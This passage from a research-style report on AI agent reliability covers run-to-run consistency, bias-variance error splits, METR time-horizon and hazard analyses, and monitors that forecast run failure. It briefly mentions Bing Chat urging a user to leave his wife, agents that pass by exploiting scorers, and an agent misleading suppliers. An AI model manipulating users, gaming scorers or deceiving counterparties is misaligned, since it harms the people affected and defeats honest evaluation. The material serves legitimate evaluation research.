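Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could to prevent variation from random sampling, but the runs still differed. Part of the reason is rounding (see the first section), which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

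A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, adds up each part and combines the results. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, so the varying server load described earlier can change the last digits of a score. Rabanser and colleagues add that the processor may schedule the parts of a calculation in a different order each time.

An error in the last digit changes the text only where two tokens are almost tied. Long outputs contain many such places. If one token in 1,000 were close enough to flip, a 5,000-token output would have a 99.3% chance of at least one flip. The repeatable software that LMSYS describes avoids these flips by fixing the order of the sums.

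Rounding can't account for all the variation in the Princeton study. The GAIA agents browsed the live web, which may change between runs. The six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their providers' default settings. Comparing their consistency with that of the other models therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of sampling. The team also warns that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, because some agents need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

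### Variation in arguments and decisions

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, instead left the temperature at 1.0, a common default. He gave six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, 19 office tasks such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting. Each model did each task ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same command, so every difference between runs of a task started with the model.

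The tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, computed with the same edit distance as in the Princeton study. The arguments, the details an agent passes to a tool, were less alike, at 0.69. To get this figure, Yagubyan lined up two runs step by step and divided the number of details they shared by the number of distinct details in either. If an agent orders milk with a quantity of 40 in one grocery run and 45 in another, the runs share one detail out of three.

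Some of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes from this scoring, which gives a step an argument score of 0 if the two runs call different tools there. Suppose one run makes four calls, and the other checks the notebook and then makes the same four calls with the same arguments. The sequence similarity is 0.8, but the argument score is 0 because the extra call puts every later call one step out of line. The true difference between the two kinds of consistency is probably smaller than the gap between the scores.

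Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs arose in the first two steps and proposed that operators monitor those steps. But his easy tasks took an average of 1.9 tool calls and his hard ones 3.0, so most runs had few later steps in which to diverge. The finding is therefore not evidence that runs with thousands of calls would also tend to diverge in the first two steps.

Vague instructions had a clearer effect. On deliberately underspecified requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, argument consistency was 0.52, against 0.72 on the other tasks. Correctness also varied with the similarity of tool sequences. In the half of model and task combinations with the more similar sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, against 61.2% in the other half. Yagubyan proposes sequence similarity as a sign of reliability that needs no answer key. The link is partly built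 in, because his marking scheme checks whether the agent called the required tools. A confusing task can also lower both similarity and correctness. He found no significant link between argument consistency and correctness, and he calls variation in arguments benign. Much of the variation in his tasks was in phrasing, but an extra zero in an order quantity would also count as variation.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent had to build a forecasting model and judge whether it would beat the historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the datasets. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

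The variance of a single decision comes partly from differences between datasets, because some contain more convincing patterns than others, and partly from differences between runs on the same dataset. If an agent says yes to a dataset with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the run-to-run variance is half of that. For Opus, two runs disagreed 12% of the time, so the run-to-run variance was 0.06, or 26% of the total variance. The share was 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra.

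A 46% share means that almost half of the variation that looks like a response to the data comes from differences between runs on the same data. Averaging five runs on one dataset would reduce Terra's variance by only 37%, because the part that comes from the dataset would remain, whereas averaging one run on each of five datasets would reduce it by 80%. The shares are uncertain. Liu calls the analysis exploratory, and there is a wide 95% interval, 58% to 92%, around the 80% rate at which all three Opus runs agreed on the 20 datasets without a real signal.

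Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than repeating the run. In datasets with nothing to find, Opus claimed 34% of the time that its model would win. Liu then added a one-sentence instruction to give a positive answer only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test, and the rate fell to 3%. Correct detections of a weak signal also fell, from 74% to 45%. Consistent decisions under one set of instructions don't show how an agent will decide under another, or whether its decisions are right.

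### Splitting error into bias and variance

An agent that is wrong in the same way every time needs a different remedy from one that is wrong at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by adapting a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of the answers around their average. Statisticians usually imagine training a model many times on different data, but Hägele and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and ran each task at least 30 times in most of their experiments. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

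One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and automated tests check the result. A passed test counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, and the error is the squared distance from a perfect score. For a test that passes with probability p, the split is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

At p = 0.8, an error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so the error-incoherence is 80%. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the average pass rate, with more weight on tests that fail often. The shopkeeper's first agent, which always fails the same 20 tasks, would score 0, and her second would score 80%.

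For multiple-choice questions, the team used the probabilities f that the model gave to each option, and split the expected cross-entropy, a measure of the distance from the correct answer y, as

E[CE(y, f)] = KL(y‖f̄) + E[KL(f̄‖f)],

where f̄ is the average forecast, computed from the logarithms of the probabilities. The first term takes the place of bias² and the second is the variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and safety questionnaires. In all three, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models wrote longer reasoning or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the team also compared runs of the same task, split at the median length. The longer runs had substantially less consistent errors but about the same average accuracy.

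This comparison removes differences in difficulty between tasks but does not show that length causes inconsistency. A model that switches between two answers will probably write more before it gives a final one, so the inconsistency may cause the length. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The correlation is still useful for forecasting, because an unusually long run is a sign that another run of the same task might fail differently.

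As theory predicts, averaging E answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E and left the bias unchanged. The shopkeeper could use this to decide how much milk to order, for example, by averaging ten recommendations before she places one order, but she can't average orders that the agent has already sent. An agent usually can't reset the world after an action, which is why Hägele and colleagues expect errors to accumulate in long runs.

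The effect of model size varied. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. It also rose with size in small models that the team trained to imitate a mathematical optimiser. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

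That conclusion drew most of the criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accepts that inconsistency increased with task length but objects that the word "incoherent" suggests something the metric does not measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever fails. Under the SWE-bench formula, a test that an agent passes 99% of the time likewise has an error-incoherence of 99%. RobertM also reads most of the results on model size as showing unchanged or falling incoherence, and sees no basis for extending them to systems far more capable than people. He argues that the small models' steady errors in the imitation experiment reflected a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

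One of the researchers replied under the essay that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model intelligence inconsistent and the result on long tasks their most robust finding. The result on long tasks is the one that matters for predicting long runs, because if failures come mostly from variance, a forecaster may estimate how often they occur but will struggle to predict which run will fail. This finding does not rule out a persistent harmful goal, because the team could measure bias only on tasks with a known correct answer.

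### Two objections to measuring consistency

Variation between runs is sometimes useful. A person who asks for ten slogans for the grocery does not want the same ten every time, and an agent that can get around an obstacle in several ways may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and let users drop trajectory consistency from the score. These are good reasons to let the content and the path vary, but they rarely apply to the result. The shopkeeper still wants every slogan to fit on the sign. Even in creative work, she can ask for consistency in whether the output is usable, what it costs and whether the agent stays within its permissions.

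A second objection is that better models will make measuring consistency unnecessary, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. The more often an agent repeats a task, the closer its accuracy must get to 100% before consistency stops mattering. Suppose two agents are 99% accurate, but one always fails the same 1% of tasks and the other has a 1% chance of failing any task on each attempt. Their outcome consistency is nearly equal, at 1 and 0.96. But if each agent repeats a randomly chosen task 100 times, the first has a 99% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 37% chance.

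### From minutes to weeks

The Princeton study stopped τ-bench tasks after five minutes and GAIA tasks after ten, which is about a thousandth of a week. Yagubyan allowed at most ten rounds of tool use, and Liu at most 40 calls. None of these tests was long enough for an agent to fill its notebook with a week of its own entries, lose the early instructions from its context, or act on a mistake it had made three days earlier.

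Every repetition also started from a clean state. In a long run, the agent changes the conditions for its own later work, so its consistency on day 1 may not carry over to day 6. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose tone and apparent personality drifted in long conversations soon after its launch in 2023. In one, it tried to persuade a user to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. An evaluator could have found repeated short chats perfectly consistent and missed the problem. To test consistency on day 6 directly, an evaluator would have to save the agent's state that day and restart several copies from it. The researchers list as an open question whether such a copy needs the full text, a summary or an explicit plan.

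The path metrics become less informative as runs get longer. If two matching runs choose the same next tool 99% of the time, they have a 97% chance of still matching after three calls and practically no chance after the 3,950 calls that GPT-6.1 Sol averaged in *AutoVend*. For such runs, comparing final balances, costs and regimes is more informative. A success rate may also be too crude, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that runs the shop well for six days and fails on the seventh from one that fails on the first morning. Agreement between short runs can suggest whether failures are spread evenly over tasks, but only longer tasks can show how the risk of failure changes over time.

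Long tasks also take a lot of time to repeat. Running a single week-long task five times with each of 15 models would take 75 weeks of agent time, and each model's success rate would still be based on only five results. If a model succeeded in all five runs, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 57% to 100%.

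## How success falls with task length

Evaluators usually study how length affects success by running many different tasks, some short and some long, which avoids having to repeat week-long tasks. METR, a non-profit research organisation, has published the best-known measurements of this kind. It times skilled people on each task to measure the task's length, then estimates the length at which an agent's chance of success drops to one half. Since 2025, analysts have disagreed about whether these measurements also show how the risk of failure changes during a task.

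### From a success curve to a time horizon

METR introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays specialists to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts every task six times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or failure.

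METR then fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length. In terms of the length itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 2^β. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

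An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task. Running the grocery for a month falls somewhere between the two, because each morning's order is a small job but depends on what the agent bought the week before.

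### Horizons at the edge of the task suite

METR estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where success crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for these were more often guesses. METR (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and doubled the number that take eight hours or more, but only to 31.

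When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that METR has added much longer tasks. The 16-hour warning was about the older suite, so it does not necessarily apply to the new values.

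Errors in the human task times add to the uncertainty. A research note by METR (2026) estimates that correcting for them could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% remains possible.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also require more progress at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's regression with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for agents than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

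### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's data. Suppose an agent has the same small chance λ of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has already got. This rate is the hazard. In a short stretch dt, a share λ dt of the runs that have not yet failed will fail, so

dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt).

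Success then declines exponentially, like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, T₅₀ = ln 2/λ. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from

T_p = T₅₀ · ln p / ln 0.5.

For p = 0.8, this gives 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The calculation in the first section, with 99% success on each of 100 steps, uses the same model but measures length in steps instead of minutes.

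Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, the exponential model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord judged that the exponential fitted METR's six example agents about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but he made no formal comparison. He suggested that a task is a chain of subtasks in which any failure is final, and that agents are therefore poor at recovering from mistakes.

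People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. It was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, but that is the value for six.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph might combine results from people of different ability.

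Other analysts soon fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, to the agents as well:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), with hazard (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1).

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape κ determines whether the hazard is constant (κ = 1), rising (κ > 1) or falling (κ < 1). Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes that in January 2026 Fergus Hamilton reported values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Zhao adds that in February Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

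Forecasts of very reliable work depend heavily on the shape parameter. If the 50% horizon is ten hours, the 99% horizon is almost nine minutes with a constant hazard, but about 30 seconds with a shape of 0.6. A falling hazard concentrates the risk at the start of a task, so the success rate drops below 99% much sooner.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Zhao argues that the withdrawal went further than the data justify. METR's curve plots success across different tasks, some of which are harder per minute than others. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one.

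| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The last column shows the hazard an analyst would compute from the averages. It nearly halves over four hours, although the hazard within each task is constant. At longer lengths, almost all successes are on easy tasks, so the apparent hazard approaches 10%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

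Zhao shows that if the hazard within each task has a Weibull shape k, a METR curve with slope β implies only that k is at least β. This assumes that tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, as long as the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks may be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply, and the curve will look exactly the same. More tasks or better timing would not distinguish these cases. In one simulation with a constant hazard in every task, fitting a Weibull curve to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53, lower than any of Hamilton's figures for leading models. Those figures therefore can't establish that the hazard falls within a task.

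A slope above 1 would be informative, because k would then have to exceed 1 too. Evaluators can check this from the published 50% and 80% horizons, since the slope is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the boundary, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

### How repeated runs separate the two

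Running the same agent twice on each task shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the table, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 25% if it is hard, which averages 53%. A single run on two-hour tasks also succeeds 53% of the time, because with a constant hazard, two separate hours carry the same risk as two consecutive hours, whatever the mixture of tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two one-hour runs both succeed more often than one two-hour run does.

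Zhao generalises this with a difficulty factor Z for each task, which makes the chance of success exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, and squaring doubles the exponent. Multiplying the length t by 2^(1/k) would also double it. Since this holds for each task, it holds for the average over all of them:

S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t),

where S₂ is the pass^k curve for two runs (the k in that name is the number of runs). The horizontal distance between the two curves reveals the shape that the single curve hides.

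Take a slope of 0.8 and the length at which one run succeeds half the time. Then S₂ = 1/(1 + 2^(0.8/k)).

| Shape k within a task | Hazard | Two runs match one run on a task longer by a factor of | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | constant | 2 | 36% |
| 2 | rises | 1.4 | 43% |

Both runs would succeed 25% of the time if all tasks of this length were equally difficult, and 50% of the time if the agent always completed half of the tasks and never completed the others. The gaps between the rows are small. With one pair of runs on each of 200 tasks of the same length, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, as large as the gap between the figures for a constant hazard and a steeply rising one. METR has only 228 tasks across all lengths, so Zhao has to pool tasks of different lengths and assume a shape for the curve.

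### METR's repeated runs

METR's repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome far more often than the success curve alone would suggest. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The basic regression treats each run as an independent draw at the success rate for its task's length, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong". For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the sets of six runs would have all succeeded or all failed.

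Zhao used this agreement to estimate 1/k for each model in METR's two public data releases, Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. An estimate below 1 means a rising hazard. The table counts the frontier models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) whose entire 95% interval was below 1.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Runs | 41,629 | 24,008 |
| Rising hazard, all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
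| Rising hazard, only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Rising hazard, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

In the older release, two runs of GPT-5 from different batches both succeeded on a task as often as one run succeeded on a task 23% longer, with an interval of 9% to 45%. If the hazard were constant, the figure would be 100%. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, the estimate was 48%, with an interval of 21% to 107%, so a constant hazard remains possible.

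No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, since many of the intervals also include values above 1. The evidence for a rising hazard is stronger in the older release. In the newer release, the evidence depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears for frontier models when Zhao keeps only the tasks that METR timed directly. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

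All of these results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. The most vulnerable is that repeated runs of the same task are independent. If a server fault spoils several runs launched together, they agree for a reason unrelated to the task, and the agreement shows up in the analysis as a rising hazard. Zhao also compared runs from different batches, but some causes of correlation could affect every batch. In the newer release, a leftover correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, would be enough to make a frontier model's estimated hazard constant.

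The analysis also assumes that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty per minute as short ones, and that changes in the mix of task sources with length don't distort the comparison. METR may have repeated some tasks more often than others, which could bias the result if the number of repeats depended on difficulty in a way that changed with length. In two artificial examples with this problem, a true value of 1 was estimated as 1.14 and 1.73. Reruns and the removal of runs with technical faults must also be unrelated to success. The estimates are valid only if METR's curve has the right form. The conclusion about direction doesn't depend on the Weibull form, but it requires risk to accumulate in the same pattern in every task, with difficulty changing only its scale.

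Random errors in the human times would bias the estimates towards a falling hazard, so they can't explain the result for the older release. Zhao did not correct for testing many models and specifications, and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding. The scripts are public.

To interpret k as a change in risk during a task, an analyst must also assume that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. But METR's short tasks include looking up a fact, while its long ones include debugging a complex system. Without the assumption, a k above 1 shows only that, for a task of given difficulty, failure grows more than proportionally with human time. This could happen because errors compound or because long tasks require harder ideas from the start.

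### Following one task from step to step

To separate these two explanations, an evaluator has to observe the same task at several lengths. The shopkeeper could run the grocery many times each for 5, 10, 20 and 30 days, with identical suppliers and customers. If the agent still had cash in 90% of the 10-day runs but only 60% of the 20-day runs, a third of the shops that had cash on day 10 would have run out by day 20. She could also plant a false stock count on day 10 in half of the runs and see how many of those recovered. Zhao recommends experiments like these, which repeatedly run nested parts of one task and inject errors. Zhao names Sinha and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Serval as researchers who have scored errors step by step or varied the length of a single task.

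*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test for agents. In the original test, psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. In this version, an agent could wait at each of 20 steps or take one marshmallow, which ended the run. Waiting to the end earned two. The researchers ran eight older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, a total of 84,540 times. They varied whether agents could see what others did, whether the instructions required them to question themselves first, and what persona they had, such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows.

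The study estimated the hazard at each step with a logistic regression,

ln[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = α_t + X_i · b,

where h_i(t) is the chance that run i ends at step t if it has lasted until then. The term α_t gives each step its own baseline risk, X_i lists the model and conditions of the run, and the coefficients b show how much each condition raises or lowers the risk. Runs that last to the end still count, as runs without a failure in 20 steps.

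Agents took the marshmallow early in 14,025 runs, about one in six. The risk of giving in was highest at the start, when 6.2% of agents took it, and then dropped to a low level. A child persona multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. If an adult persona had a 1% risk per step, it would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 steps, while a child persona would have an 8% risk per step and a 19% chance of lasting that long. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of giving in by 10%. Without personas, nearly every agent waited to the end.

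Zhao's problem also applies to the early peak in the combined data. Combinations of model and persona with a high hazard drop out first, so the average hazard would fall even if no agent's hazard changed. A late rise is harder to explain this way, because a mixture of constant hazards can only produce a falling one. Bogdanov and colleagues found such a rise in the last six steps for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, after an early peak, so the risk changed during the task for at least some models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had only the early peak.

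A few of the paper's summary figures are inconsistent. Runs reportedly lasted 16.5 steps on average, and agents that gave in typically did so after about 17. But 82% of runs lasted all 20 steps, which accounts for almost the whole average, so most of the others must have ended well before step 17. The paper also emphasises that agents that reasoned more densely before giving in contradicted themselves more often, but the correlation was only 0.04. The shapes of these curves may not apply to agents that repair software or run a shop, because taking or leaving a marshmallow is a choice between two permitted options, and no mistake carries over to the next step. The same method could be used for those agents if evaluators recorded the step at which each run failed.

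### What the curve can forecast

A success curve can forecast the average success rate on new tasks of the same kind as those it was fitted to. The forecast can be accurate even if the theory of failure behind it is wrong, because Zhao's three hazard shapes all produce the same average. Nguyen and Fithian tested forecasts on tasks left out of the fit, and their flexible curves scored better overall than METR's straight-line version. The difference was greatest on short tasks, so the choice of curve does matter there.

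Forecasts for other kinds of work need their own data. A note on limitations by METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to 21%. The type of work mattered more than its length, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

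Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from company data of this kind that METR's chart greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that agents can complete. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The shopkeeper therefore can't infer her agent's chance of getting through a month of trading directly from a software horizon.

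The curve also cannot determine whether a given run will succeed. At the horizon, it gives a 50% chance of success, which is the least informative forecast possible. Because tasks differ so much, the result of a single earlier run of the same task is much more informative. In Zhao's example with a shape of 2, an agent that has completed a task once has an 86% chance of completing it again, and one that has failed has a 14% chance of success. Knowing the earlier result lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.12. Even with a constant hazard, the chance of a second success is 73%. Similarly, a monitor that seems to detect trouble early in a run may only be detecting that the task is hard.

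The horizon is shorter for an operator who needs several successes in a row. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over models, that length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would then have a four-run horizon of a little over four hours.

A forecast of success also leaves out how the agent behaves. Before fitting the curve, METR's staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer and rescore them, so the horizon doesn't show how often an agent cheats. If two grocery agents finished the month in profit equally often, their success curves would be identical even if one misled suppliers every week.

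## Forecasting the outcome from the start of a run

Before a run begins, a success curve gives it the same chance of success as every other run of the task. Once the run is under way, a forecaster has more information. If the grocery agent has run out of milk three times by day 10 and keeps sending the supplier the same rejected order, the shopkeeper will expect a worse month than she did on day 1. Researchers have tried to automate this judgement with programs that read a prefix, the part of a run completed so far, and estimate how the run will end. A reliable forecast would let an operator stop a failing run early or call in a person. But some tasks are much harder than others, so a program can appear to forecast runs well when it is only identifying which tasks are hard.

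### How to train a predictor on unfinished runs

The training data are finished runs with known results. Each run supplies many examples, one for every point where someone could have interrupted it. The predictor receives the prefix, which is the run up to that point, and learns to estimate something that only became known later.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels every prefix of a run with the run's final result. A failed run of 20 steps becomes 21 examples of failure, including one from before the agent has done anything. Each example is weighted 1/21 so that long runs don't dominate the training. A failed run and a successful run may begin with the same steps, so the same input can have both labels, and the predictor can then learn only how often that beginning leads to failure.

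*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability that a run will fail within the next H steps, called the warning window. If H is 3 and a run fails at step 20, only the prefixes from step 17 onward count as examples of failure. With an infinite window, the label is again the run's final result. In tests on four benchmarks, longer windows consistently gave earlier warnings. On some benchmarks, the predictor also caught a smaller share of the failures with longer windows, because the examples of failure included prefixes in which little had yet gone wrong.

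The predictor also needs a compact description of each prefix. Shi and colleagues use about 500 numbers: counts of the agent's edits, tests and errors, how long ago each last happened, and a condensed form of the text of its actions and the replies. Where a benchmark publishes the correct solution, they also measure how much of it the agent has already touched. Early stopping saved 26% of steps with all of these features, 25% without the comparison with the correct solution, and 16% without the counts and timings.

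Huang and colleagues sort each step into one of 16 or 32 learned categories and pass the categories to a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary after every step. The same rejected order can therefore indicate a low risk the first time and a high risk after five failed repairs.

An operator still has to choose the risk score at which the monitor gives a warning. Suppose the shopkeeper has records of 99 profitable months. She takes the highest risk score from each month, sorts the 99 scores from low to high and uses the 90th as her threshold. A new profitable month then has about a 10% chance of setting off a false alarm, if conditions stay the same. With this kind of 10% limit on false alarms, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Two older methods caught at least 81% on three of the benchmarks, but only shortly before the runs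 ended.

When few runs fail, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate can give more false warnings than correct ones. For example, if 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the monitor flags 80% of the failed runs and 10% of the successful ones, it gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones.

### Choosing when to abstain

Forecasting software can wait to predict a run's outcome until success or failure is likely enough. To make benchmarks cheaper by stopping runs whose result was already clear, Shi and colleagues trained one predictor for success and another for failure. After each step, the software stops the run if the estimated probability of either outcome reaches the threshold set for it. Otherwise, the agent continues and the benchmark scores the finished run as usual.

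The test covered more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, a threshold of 0.95 stopped 35% of runs early, and 95% of those forecasts were right. This saved 26% of steps and changed the agents' measured success rates by 1.1 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.75 saved 63% of steps, but the average change rose to 4.1 points.

The two predictors were not equally useful on every benchmark, a difference that a single predictor with one accuracy figure would have hidden. On Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, the failure predictor stopped 28% of runs at a threshold of 0.90 and was correct on 97% of those, while the success predictor stopped none.

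For each test, Shi and colleagues left one agent out of the training data but kept the other agents' runs of the same tasks. This suits their purpose of scoring a new agent on a familiar benchmark, though it doesn't show how well the method would forecast a new task. Huang and colleagues likewise state that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents. In both cases, part of the predictor's skill may come from having learned which tasks agents usually fail.

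### How task difficulty inflates a monitor's score

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with two programming tasks. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A monitor could ignore the run and always report a 10% risk of failure for the easy task and 90% for the hard one. Its AUROC would depend on how it ranks the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one.

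| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | right order |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong order |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every run has the same risk, so the AUROC is 0.5. The monitor would help somewhat in deciding which task to give the agent, but not in deciding whether to stop a run.

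Benchmarks with many tasks make the problem worse. The overall score is a weighted average,

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross,

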